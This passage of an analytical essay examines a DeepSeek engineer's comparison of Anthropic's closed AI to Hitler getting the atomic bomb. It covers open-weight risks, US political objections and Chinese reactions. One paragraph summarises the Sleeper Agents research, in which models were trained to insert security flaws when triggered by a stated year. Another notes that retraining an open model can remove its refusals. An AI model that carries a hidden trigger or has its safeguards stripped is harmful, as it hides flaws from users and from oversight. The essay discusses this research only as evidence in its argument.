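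DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌) in 2024 that DeepSeek would not follow them and go closed. He argued that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology changes so fast. He was able to ignore investors because DeepSeek grew out of his own hedge fund. Its openness has therefore depended largely on one man's judgement, even though openness is meant to stop a few people from controlling AI.

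He is also acquiring investors. In the week before Liu's essay, DeepSeek had reportedly hired Citic Securities and three other banks to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). A funding round before the listing reportedly valued it at about $74 billion. The Information, an American technology news site, reported that the battery maker CATL planned to invest. The site's article *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa) traced DeepSeek's need for money to alarm at a closed American model. Investors who buy shares at that price will expect large profits, and they may ask why the company's main product is free. DeepSeek could answer that it earns money by running its models for customers, whom openness brings in. But it will have to keep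 those customers after cheaper competitors start to run the same models.

The Chinese government's wishes also matter. It has reasons to favor open release for now, since the models spread Chinese technology abroad and make American restrictions look mean. But a government that censors essays can also forbid a company to publish a model, and it would be more likely to do so if the model had serious military uses. Liu does not discuss this possibility, although it is the easiest way for his fourth step to fail and neither he nor Liang could prevent it.

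V4.1 Flash will remain available whatever happens to the company, but it will be out of date within a year or so, and people will still need someone to publish its successor.

### The danger of misuse

Criminals can download an open model as easily as students can, and low prices help them too. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The maker of an open model cannot close an attacker's account or stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards.

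Defenders of open models usually reply that the right measure is the additional harm these models cause. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues for comparing what people can do with an open model to what they could already do with closed models, search engines and older tools, and then allowing for how well defences work. The British report partly supports this reply. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The attackers who used resold access also show that criminals can get access to closed models.

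Still, making an old crime much easier to commit can do a lot of damage. Many hospitals and small firms don't follow good security practice, and they were safer when attacking them took more effort.

Another reply is that defenders get open models too, and have some time to prepare. If open models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, companies can use the best closed models to repair their software before similar abilities become openly available. This is probably the best practical defence of open models as they are now, but it depends on the delay Liu wants to eliminate. He thinks everyone should have the most advanced AI, in which case attackers and defenders would receive it on the same day. His own comparison with the atomic bomb suggests that this would be unsafe.

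Open release also affects Anthropic's rule against helping people to seize power, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. A general planning a coup could do this with an open-weight model. Closed weights prevent that, but Anthropic could still remove the refusals itself, so the public has to trust the company in a way that open weights would not require. Which is safer depends on whether one is more afraid of a few powerful companies or of the worst people among millions of users. Liu worries only about the companies and does not explain why.

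### American objections to Chinese open models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models in American business. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the chairs found that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the programming tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

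The usual answer is that an open model is safer than a Chinese service. A company that runs V4.1 Flash on its own computers sends no data to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and DeepSeek cannot switch the model off. The company can also disconnect the model from the internet, test it and retrain it. This answer addresses the fear of spying well, at least for companies that run the model themselves.

It deals less well with the fear that a model might contain a hidden fault. Nobody can look through 552 billion numbers and see what they will make a model do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the fault themselves, so the experiment is not evidence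 that any Chinese company has done so, but it shows why a buyer's tests might miss one. A closed model could contain the same kind of fault, and its customers would have even less chance of finding it, though they may trust its maker more.

The committee chairs recommended that the United States build up its own open models, which were further behind than the Chinese ones. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed leaders by about six months in December. If Amazon or another American company closed that gap, people would have most of the access Liu asks for without relying on DeepSeek.

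## Testing the Hitler and atomic bomb analogy

Liu could have argued for open AI without comparing Anthropic to Hitler. He had already written that he didn't trust Anthropic to share the best AI, and readers could judge whether he was right by looking at what Anthropic does. The comparison adds a claim about how bad it would be if Anthropic kept such AI to itself. That claim is harder to check because Hitler never got the bomb.

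### Two readings

On a strategic reading, Liu means that some technologies are so powerful that their first owner can dominate everyone else, and that advanced AI is one of them. On a moral reading, he means that Anthropic resembles Hitler, either in what it wants or in what it would be willing to do.

박 told Korean readers that Liu had gone as far as likening Anthropic to Hitler, while SecurityLab interpreted the analogy as a strategic argument.

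The grammar supports SecurityLab's reading, since strictly Liu is only ranking two outcomes by severity. Someone can likewise say that a flood did as much damage as the Blitz without comparing the river to the Nazis.

But a river has no intentions, while both of Liu's outcomes involve somebody who gains great power and might use it, so readers will naturally pair Anthropic with Hitler. They would be partly right even if Liu meant only the strategic point, because he could have used a real example of one country getting the bomb first. The United States alone had it from 1945 to 1949. "As serious as Truman getting the atomic bomb before Stalin" describes the same technology and a similar head start, but it would frighten far fewer people. Liu's version is worse because of Hitler's character, so he relied on that character whether or not he meant to attribute it to Anthropic.

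A Chinese retelling on Phoenix ran into the same difficulty. Its writer removed both names but still needed a villain, so Anthropic became "a certain closed-source company" that monopolises the best AI, and Hitler became "extremist forces" that get weapons before the Allies.

Liu's word "especially" (特别是) also fits the strategic reading badly. Liu uses it to single out Anthropic without giving a reason, though OpenAI keeps its best models closed too. If the danger were simply that one company had the best AI, it would not matter which company it was.

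Zhang calls it "obviously abhorrent" to compare anyone innocent of crimes against humanity to Hitler, "let alone someone with a Jewish mother". She means Amodei, although Liu named only Anthropic. She guesses that Liu saw the comparison as a fair rebuke because Amodei has condemned the Chinese political system so sweepingly. This would explain the word "especially", but Liu doesn't mention Amodei or anything he has said about China. It would also be a poor defence, because an exaggerated accusation from Amodei would not make Liu's accurate.

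### What the comparison assumes

Even on the strategic reading, Liu has to assume that being first would give Anthropic lasting control, that Anthropic would abuse that control on a terrible scale, and that the world would be safer if its rivals got there before it or at the same time.

Liu's account of the bad future does not support the claim about scale. In his "2077" society, most people have weak AI and little chance of rising. That would be grim, but Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews and planned to starve tens of millions of people in the Soviet Union. The two outcomes would be equally severe only if Anthropic committed similar violence, which Liu never suggests, or if the inequality lasted so long that its harm accumulated over many generations. The "forever" in his riddle allows for the second possibility, but he doesn't argue for it. He admitted to exaggerating, so he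 may not have believed that the two were equal.

The other two assumptions are about what happens when one side gets a decisive technology first, and the history of the bomb provides some evidence on both.

### The race with Germany

The fear Liu borrows was real in 1939. German chemists had split the uranium atom in Berlin the previous December, and physicists who had fled Hitler understood that a bomb might follow. In a letter drafted largely by one of them, Leo Szilard, Einstein (1939) warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over. He suggested this might be because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments on uranium.

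This was thin evidence about a weapon that might not be possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes a passage in which Einstein expects a chain reaction to release vast amounts of power but calls a bomb "conceivable -- though much less certain". He imagined a bomb carried into a port by boat. Still, it was reasonable to act, because nobody could rule out a German bomb and the consequences of being wrong were enormous.

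Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Its army started a uranium project in September 1939 but decided early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Mark Walker's history *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how the work then continued on a laboratory scale, while the American project grew to employ more than 100,000 people. In early 1945, Germany's last experimental reactor, at Haigerloch, failed to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago had done in December 1942.

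The Allies learned most of this late in 1944, when an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg and went through the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose job had worried Einstein. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he heard that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The evidence for Groves' remark is Rotblat's memory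 of it four decades later, but the project certainly continued after the reason Rotblat and many others had joined it no longer applied.

Rotblat also asked his colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Liu's account of the thrill he gets from a faster kernel is much the same.

Someone who joins a race out of fear of a particular rival should be able to say what would end that fear, as Rotblat could. Liu does not say what would convince him that Anthropic was not about to gain permanent control. The small gap between the best closed and open models is some evidence that Anthropic isn't.

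### The American monopoly

The Allies won the race, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. So the bomb did harm even though the better side built it first. But the United States did not gain lasting control over other countries. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

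The monopoly also gave American leaders little control over events while it lasted. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. Another is that Soviet spies at Los Alamos, chiefly Klaus Fuchs, supplied the design that the Soviet Union copied for its first bomb.

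The other reason was restraint. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman didn't try it. Hitler was already fighting a war of conquest and would hardly have held back. Rotblat came to think that he had been wrong to hope that Hitler could be deterred, and that Hitler's last order from his bunker might well have been to destroy London.

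The strategic reading therefore depends on the moral one. A head start in atomic weapons could lead to domination only if the country that had it was prepared to threaten or kill on a huge scale before others caught up. The United States had the head start and largely did not use it that way. To show that Anthropic's lead would be as dangerous as Hitler's would have been, Liu would have to address how Anthropic would behave, and his only claim about its behavior is that it wouldn't make its AI open and cheap.

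Liu could answer that AI, unlike a bomb, can help design its successor. If AI speeds up AI research, a company might stay ahead without threatening anyone. This is the best argument for his fear, and it doesn't require the bomb analogy. But if Ding is right in ChinAI, AI will change the balance of power slowly, whereas a bomb changes it on the day it is ready.

Several people in the 1940s thought the world would be safer if no country had the bomb alone. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the weapon, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill was appalled. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its bombs over to an international authority, but only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed. That year Congress also stopped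 the government from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and the British made their own by 1952.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944. He explained half a century later that he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous, which is very close to Liu's reasoning. People still disagree about whether he made the world safer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, probably in part because governments fear retaliation. But Hall helped Stalin get the bomb, and in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

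### Changing the names

If Liu's argument is about power rather than Anthropic in particular, it should also apply to other companies. One test is to ask whether society would turn out communist or 2077 if DeepSeek controlled the world's most advanced AI forever.

Liu answers that DeepSeek publishes its models, so it would not have them to itself, and people unhappy with DeepSeek could run the same model without it. This is a fair distinction, based on what the company does rather than who owns it. But this openness protects the public only as long as DeepSeek keeps publishing. If DeepSeek withheld its best model, it would be in the position Liu fears. By his reasoning, it would then deserve the same comparison, and Anthropic would no longer deserve it if it published its weights.

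Liu's comparison is more plausible with the Chinese state in Anthropic's place, and nothing Liu writes rules out that substitution. Unlike Anthropic, which can refuse to serve customers but not arrest them, a state has police, prisons and an army. The Chinese government already censors what its citizens read. If it controlled the most advanced AI forever, people in China could not vote it out or appeal to an independent court. Anyone who accepts Liu's reasoning about Anthropic has at least as much reason to fear that outcome.

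With that substitution, Liu's sentence is close to what Amodei has argued since January 2025. Both describe a race, and Liu's phrase "before the Allies" implies that the right side should win it, as Amodei believes the United States and its allies should. But in the surrounding sentences, Liu says that everyone should have the technology.

The same test applies to Amodei's argument. If Anthropic or the American government takes the place of the Communist Party, he will answer that elections, courts and a free press can restrain them. Those restraints are real, but they were designed for governments, and no one elects the head of Anthropic. AI could also weaken them. If it lets a ruler do without soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, as Anthropic itself warns, an American ruler could do without them too. Still, a dangerous technology is safer in a country with such restraints than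 in one without them, so the swap damages Amodei's argument less than Liu's.

### Taking the bomb literally

Liu compares Anthropic to Hitler with the atomic bomb to argue that the most advanced AI should be openly and cheaply available to everyone. But if advanced AI is as dangerous as the bomb, releasing it this way resembles publishing the bomb's design online and selling uranium at a discount, and DeepSeek is doing something much worse than Anthropic. Taken literally, the comparison is therefore an argument for restricting access to the technology.

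The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might mean fewer wars, because each would fear retaliation. But he wanted the weapons to spread slowly, and to governments. An anonymous person with a downloaded model is much harder to deter than a government, which can be found and has cities to lose.

Liu's best reply is that he was comparing unequal power, not destructiveness. Hitler with the bomb would have been terrible because nobody else could have stood up to him, and an Anthropic with far better AI than anyone else would be in a similar position. Unlike a bomb, AI also has many peaceful uses, so sharing it does good as well as restoring the balance. China's government made a version of this argument after its first nuclear test, in October 1964, when it said it had built a bomb to break the great powers' nuclear monopoly.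 The United States had hinted more than once in the 1950s that it might use nuclear weapons against China. Given that history, a Chinese engineer might reasonably see monopoly as the main danger.

The reply makes sense of the essay, but it also weakens the comparison. A German bomb was frightening because Hitler could have used it to destroy cities, not just because it would have created inequality between countries. If advanced AI gives Anthropic some comparable means of forcing people to obey, an open release gives the same means to everyone who can afford the chips. If it does not, Anthropic's control might be unfair and expensive for the rest of the world, but it would not be comparable to Hitler having the bomb.

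Liu's reply works for abilities that are dangerous only while one party has them. An AI's ability to find software flaws is partly of this kind, since the owners of the software can use it to repair them. Other abilities are dangerous no matter who has them, and if everyone has them, everyone's safety depends on the most reckless person. Help with making a biological weapon belongs to this second group, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a disease takes to spread. An open-weight model, however, comes as a single file, and its maker cannot be sure of releasing the first kind of ability without the second.

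### Amodei's own comparisons

Amodei used a nuclear comparison eight months before Liu did. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he criticised the American decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. "I think this is crazy," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) has a longer version in which the seller brags that Boeing made the casings, though an editor probably added the word "bragging", which is in brackets.

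Amodei's joke about Boeing mocks people who defend the sales because an American company makes the product. Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest in Anthropic, in a deal with Microsoft worth up to $15 billion. Amodei was therefore mocking the business of one of his own investors, which suggests that he meant what he said.

His reason for choosing nuclear weapons is much like Liu's, since both have in mind a huge imbalance of power. American Bazaar reports that he compared future AI to a population of 100 million, each smarter than any Nobel laureate, controlled by a single country. Like Liu, he hedges, saying "a bit like", and casts the other side as the villain. He compares China to North Korea, a poor and isolated dictatorship, although China is one of the world's largest economies and has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Unlike a warhead, an H200 chip has civilian as well as military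 uses, since it can run a hospital's software or help train a military model.

Amodei's comparison suits his policy, since the usual response to a dangerous weapon is to keep it from spreading. Liu's comparison also suits Amodei's policy, which is its main weakness as an argument for Liu's. But Amodei would not like everything that follows from his own comparison. If advanced AI is like a nuclear weapon, it is odd for a private company to build it and sell subscriptions to it, since Congress transferred ownership of fissile material from private companies to the government in 1946.

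Amodei had encountered the idea of sharing such a weapon among rivals when he worked at OpenAI. In 2017 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested selling AGI to governments, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei thought this was tantamount to treason and considered resigning. Brockman's plan would have sold AGI to five countries, while Liu's would share it with everybody, but both were meant to prevent any one country from dominating the others.

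Hagey and Jin also report that Amodei compared the court battle between Sam Altman and Elon Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. He did so privately, in messages or conversations with colleagues, and the comparison became public only through people who spoke to the reporters, whereas Liu published his own. In their account, Amodei did not say which man was which. He used the comparison to avoid taking sides, which leaves Anthropic as the decent party looking on, while Liu uses Hitler to tell readers that they must take a side.

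By Zhang's standard, Amodei's remark is no better than Liu's, since neither Altman nor Musk has committed crimes against humanity. It may only have been a bitter joke about two competitors he disliked. But Amodei had also made a comparison to Hitler, which is relevant to anyone offended by Liu's sentence on his behalf.

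## How the companies, Chinese readers and observers responded

### The companies

DeepSeek had said nothing in public about the essay by 18 September, when Zhang reported that the company had neither supported Liu nor asked him to take it down. Outsiders could see that the essay was still on his WeChat page, but a manager's request to remove it or add a disclaimer would normally stay private. Liu wrote on 15 September that he was not speaking for any employer, but did not indicate whether anyone had suggested that he say so.

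General news searches found no later statement by DeepSeek, no comment from Anthropic, Amodei or other Anthropic staff, and no coverage of the episode after 20 September. The searches were not thorough for October to December, so they could have missed a remark in an interview or a post on X.

DeepSeek is nearly always silent, so it would probably have said nothing about the essay regardless of what Liang Wenfeng thought of it. When Thorbecke wrote about the company in November 2025, Liang had not appeared in public since a meeting with Xi Jinping that February. DeepSeek was also reportedly preparing to sell shares, which gave it reason to avoid quarreling with a foreign rival or punishing the engineer behind a central part of the new model. Leaving the essay up suggests only that the company could tolerate it.

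Anthropic's silence is even less informative. Large companies seldom answer a personal blog post by a competitor's employee, and a reply would have publicized the Hitler comparison to many customers who had never heard of Liu. Amodei had also just set out his views on China at length, so anyone who wanted his side could read it.

### What readers in China made of it

Reports gave the essay's readership as "over 100,000" because WeChat stops showing the public an exact figure at that point. Authors can still see it, and Liu wrote in the follow-up note that the essay had drawn 十几万 views (about 110,000 to 190,000). On Zhihu, the topic that reached first place was the essay's title, according to Wallstreetcn, so people could have clicked on it without knowing it mentioned Anthropic. Neither the view count nor the ranking measures how many readers agreed with him.

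Zhang found the comments on Zhihu, on the social media app Xiaohongshu and under the essay "overwhelmingly supportive". Some wrote that DeepSeek had shown the most commitment to "an inclusive vision". Others dismissed Amodei's warnings about major risks as stale alarmism, or accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "wantonly destroying all that is beautiful". The harshest called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

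These readers all sided with Liu, but they did not all agree with him. His comparison only works if AI is at least as powerful as Amodei says, so someone who dismisses talk of great danger from AI as hype cannot easily accept that Anthropic's control of it would be as grave as Hitler having the bomb. Readers can also praise DeepSeek's openness without accepting the comparison to Hitler. Of Zhang's examples, only the last two insults are as fierce as Liu's sentence.

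The comments are a poor guide to what Chinese AI researchers think, though they do show that a Chinese engineer could write such a sentence under his own name and be applauded for it. Many researchers use these sites, but so do students, investors and people who just like DeepSeek. With about 150,000 views, even a thousand comments would come from fewer than one reader in a hundred, and people who feel strongly are the most likely to comment. WeChat also lets account owners choose which comments other readers see. A Chinese researcher who admired Anthropic would have had little to gain by defending it that week, just after Amodei called for measures to restrict China's AI industry.

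Liu thought the top answers on Zhihu were decent and joked that this showed its users had good reading comprehension. He said that many people under the essay itself were debating DeepSeek's and Anthropic's attitudes toward open AI, and that some on Xiaohongshu had already announced that DeepSeek was hitting back at Anthropic. He complained that certain people who had studied journalism had a talent for hype, and asked everyone to pay more attention to what the essay was about.

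His praise for Zhihu is the best evidence that some readers cared mainly about the lost craft. He also wrote that many people had felt the same nostalgia, and he quoted a passage he particularly liked from the comments. But he thought most had focused on the last part. 박 likewise attributed the essay's spread to the criticism of Anthropic.

One reader asked what prompt had produced the essay. According to DoNews, Liu replied that he had written it by hand. The DoNews writer found it ironic that a man who fears AI will replace him had to prove that AI had not written his farewell.

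Chinese objections to the Hitler comparison are harder to find. Liu's fairly detailed list of reactions that bothered him includes no Chinese reader who called the comparison unfair or offensive. He never mentions Hitler in the note. He wrote it before the Korean and Russian headlines about Hitler appeared, so he may not have known yet which sentence would be picked up abroad. Some readers surely did object, since "overwhelmingly supportive" does not mean unanimous, but an objection under the essay would have needed Liu's permission to appear. Some Chinese researchers do hold a more moderate view of Anthropic. Yao Shunyu resigned from the company in 2025 partly because of its language about China, but still recommended it to other physicists.

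Liu said the argument abroad was about the word "communism" and included political rants and personal attacks. Foreign readers had also seized on his aside about getting past the censors. He said he wrote it because he did not know enough to judge communism. That may be true, as the aside reads like a joke. But a writer in China could hardly have admitted in a second post on the same platform that he was trying to get past the censors, and somebody involved in the Wallstreetcn reprint was nervous enough to put asterisks in "Hitler".

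### What editors thought the story was

Chinese technology editors mostly presented the essay as the story of a man replacing himself. An early Phoenix article, published on 15 September, called it another masterpiece from the AI world and focused on two of its bleakest lines, one about humanity not hesitating to destroy itself and the other about Liu's wish to be his own revolutionary. Huxiu reprinted the essay the next morning under a headline about Liu writing the AI that will hasten his own replacement. Wallstreetcn described the essay as a dignified farewell to the age of handicraft, and complained that people on various platforms had read too much geopolitics and company rivalry into it.

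Not every Chinese editor felt obliged to cut the Hitler comparison, as IT Home did. Editors at Huxiu, a large Chinese business site, put it prominently in the last of five key points above the text, where it applies to OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Guancha went furthest in presenting the essay as part of a fight with Anthropic. On Xiaohongshu, Liu had already seen the essay described as a counterattack, and rejected that reading on the evening of 15 September. Guancha's article appeared on NetEase the following afternoon. The reading therefore seems to have started with ordinary users and reached the press later, which is some evidence against the suspicion that editors invented it.

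Guancha quotes a commenter who pictured Liu sitting up at two in the morning, thinking about how to pass on the fire instead of how to keep his job. Most of the article is about Liu's craft, in much the same tone, but it also cites a report in The Information that American companies were restricting their own use of Claude. Nvidia was keeping outside commercial models away from its important chip design work and using its own open models there. Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies, was teaching customers to insist that AI suppliers keep none of their data. The arms maker Northrop Grumman ran open models in rooms with no connection to the outside.

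These examples support open models better than the insult does, because the companies are American and have no reason to take DeepSeek's side. But they have little to do with Liu's fear that a supplier will keep the best AI from everyone else. Nvidia and Northrop Grumman are concerned about a supplier seeing their secrets. A closed company could satisfy Nvidia by promising to delete its data and still refuse to share its best AI.

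Spanish-language coverage presented the danger as American. EFE, the Spanish news agency, reported from Beijing that a DeepSeek engineer had warned about the most advanced AI ending up with American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color carried the story as *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) and put the United States in the headline. RT did the same, using the stronger word "monopoly", and contrasted a closed American system with DeepSeek's open one.

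Liu divides companies by what they release, not by where they are. He wrote in the follow-up note that he hoped "we", or other AI companies that believed in openness and sharing, would build the strongest AI before "certain companies" did. That group would include an American company that published its best model and exclude a Chinese company that didn't. The outlets' summary is understandable, though, since both companies Liu names are American. RT belongs to the Russian state and has an obvious interest in that summary, but EFE has no such interest and arrived at almost the same headline.

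Korean newspapers and Russia's SecurityLab treated the comparison itself as the news. SecurityLab wrote under its headline that the dispute over AI had got as far as nuclear analogies.

Zhang writes that Liu received sympathetic coverage in China, citing the state-owned business outlet Yicai as one example. But an editor can sympathize with Liu over the loss of his craft without agreeing with him about Anthropic, and Yicai's English service led with his forecast about his own work. Chinese state media separately criticized Amodei that week for wanting to restrict China's AI industry, and Sputnik relayed that criticism to readers abroad.

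### ChinaTalk's explanation

Zhang sees Liu's essay as a sign that Chinese AI engineers are turning against their American colleagues. These engineers know the American AI community better than almost anyone else in China. They read its papers, meet its researchers at conferences and have tended to see them as people like themselves. She thinks they are now starting to conclude that the American community is motivated only by hostility to China.

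Her explanation begins with a conversation that summer in Seoul, on the sidelines of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. She was talking to a Chinese man who has worked around AI for years and reads the research, though he is not an engineer. She told him that Amodei wants export controls because he believes in democracy and thinks democracies must stay ahead in AI. Baffled, the man asked, "It's this straightforward?" and whether there was really nothing else.

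Zhang thinks there really is nothing else, or at least that Amodei means what he says. She traces the earnestness of the American debate first to effective altruism, a movement that tries to reason out how to do the most good and has long influenced people who worry about AI. The same conclusions suit politicians and officials in Washington who want AI to secure America's place in the world. The two groups find each other strange, but both are sincere.

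Zhang then distinguishes two Chinese audiences. Political analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as their American counterparts, but with distrust, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades. They search company accounts and opinion polls for the real motive and expect to find a coordinated plan against China. She thinks they miss how deeply Americans believe what they say and how bitterly Americans fight among themselves, though she does not think their methods are wrong.

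Chinese technologists grew up with an international outlook. Until recently they thought they shared Americans' hopes for technology and practical interest in business. Amodei once belonged to that world too. He worked for the Chinese company Baidu and co-wrote its 2015 paper on recognising speech in English and Mandarin. According to Zhang, Chinese engineers have now discovered that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War, and have reacted with fury and increasingly radical opinions.

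Zhang does not claim that Chinese thinkers lack convictions of their own, or that ideology alone drives American policy, since a trillion-dollar company also has to make money.

### How well the explanation holds up

Zhang's point about analysts fits what they wrote. Two weeks before Liu's essay, Yuyuan Tantian had set Amodei's hopes for humanity beside Anthropic's coming share sale and the American public's unease, which is much the method Zhang describes. But this reasoning doesn't require a Maoist education, since Michael Burry, an American, also took Anthropic's warnings for sales talk.

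That theory does not easily explain Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic and went public on 8 September with a warning of catastrophe that alarmed Congress. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, reports that Coxon said he would gain nothing if his words raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested. His case shows that some people at Anthropic believed the warnings when they did not stand to profit from them, though it does not show that Amodei is equally sincere or that either man is right. Zhang writes that Coxon's resignation frightened ordinary Americans while China looked on sceptically.

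Her claim about engineers is harder to establish. The comments alone are not enough to support it, for the reasons above. The man in Seoul was puzzled rather than furious, and he was not an engineer. Liu is an angry engineer, but he does not accuse Anthropic of being anti-Chinese in either the essay or the note. In the note he says that he had criticised in passing a company he had never much liked, but he does not say why he disliked it. The objection he put in writing is that Anthropic will not share its AI. Anthropic's policy towards China may well explain his dislike, but that is an inference, though a natural one.

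Opinion appears to have hardened since January 2025, when Amodei published an essay on DeepSeek. A Chinese policy specialist described discussions of it in WeChat groups of leading AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many of them thought that Amodei "isn't entirely wrong" but had left out inconvenient facts and was being small-minded, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. One engineer complained about Amodei, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Twenty months later, Liu singled out Anthropic, and strangers were calling it barely human.

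That apparently large change is based on comparing what professionals said in private groups with comments from people who chose to post in public, where people are usually ruder. A fair test would follow the same engineers over time or look at what they do. Ending collaborations with Americans, turning down jobs abroad or moving into military work would be much better evidence of radicalisation than an insult. Liu himself stayed in his job and kept helping to publish models that Americans can download for free.

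Chinese opinion of Anthropic was also more mixed than the September comments suggest. Anthropic made its first distillation accusation in February 2026, on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company to demand that it remove Claude's safeguards for military use. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a survey of Chinese reactions to the clash with the Pentagon, takes its subtitle from a commentator who called Anthropic's people "idealists" and expected power to crush them. The commentator had noticed both the conviction and the infighting that Zhang says Chinese observers often miss.

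Chinese engineers would still have reason to be angry if they believed Amodei was sincere, although Zhang's account can also leave the impression that their anger rests on a misunderstanding. An engineer in Hangzhou cannot buy Claude or the best Nvidia chips, whatever Amodei's motives are. He may find a sincere opponent harder to deal with than a cynical one, because a company that only wanted money would be glad to have him as a customer. Believing in Amodei's sincerity might still ease some of the anger, and it would give engineers who think safety is a pretext a reason to read Anthropic's safety research or support a joint slowdown.
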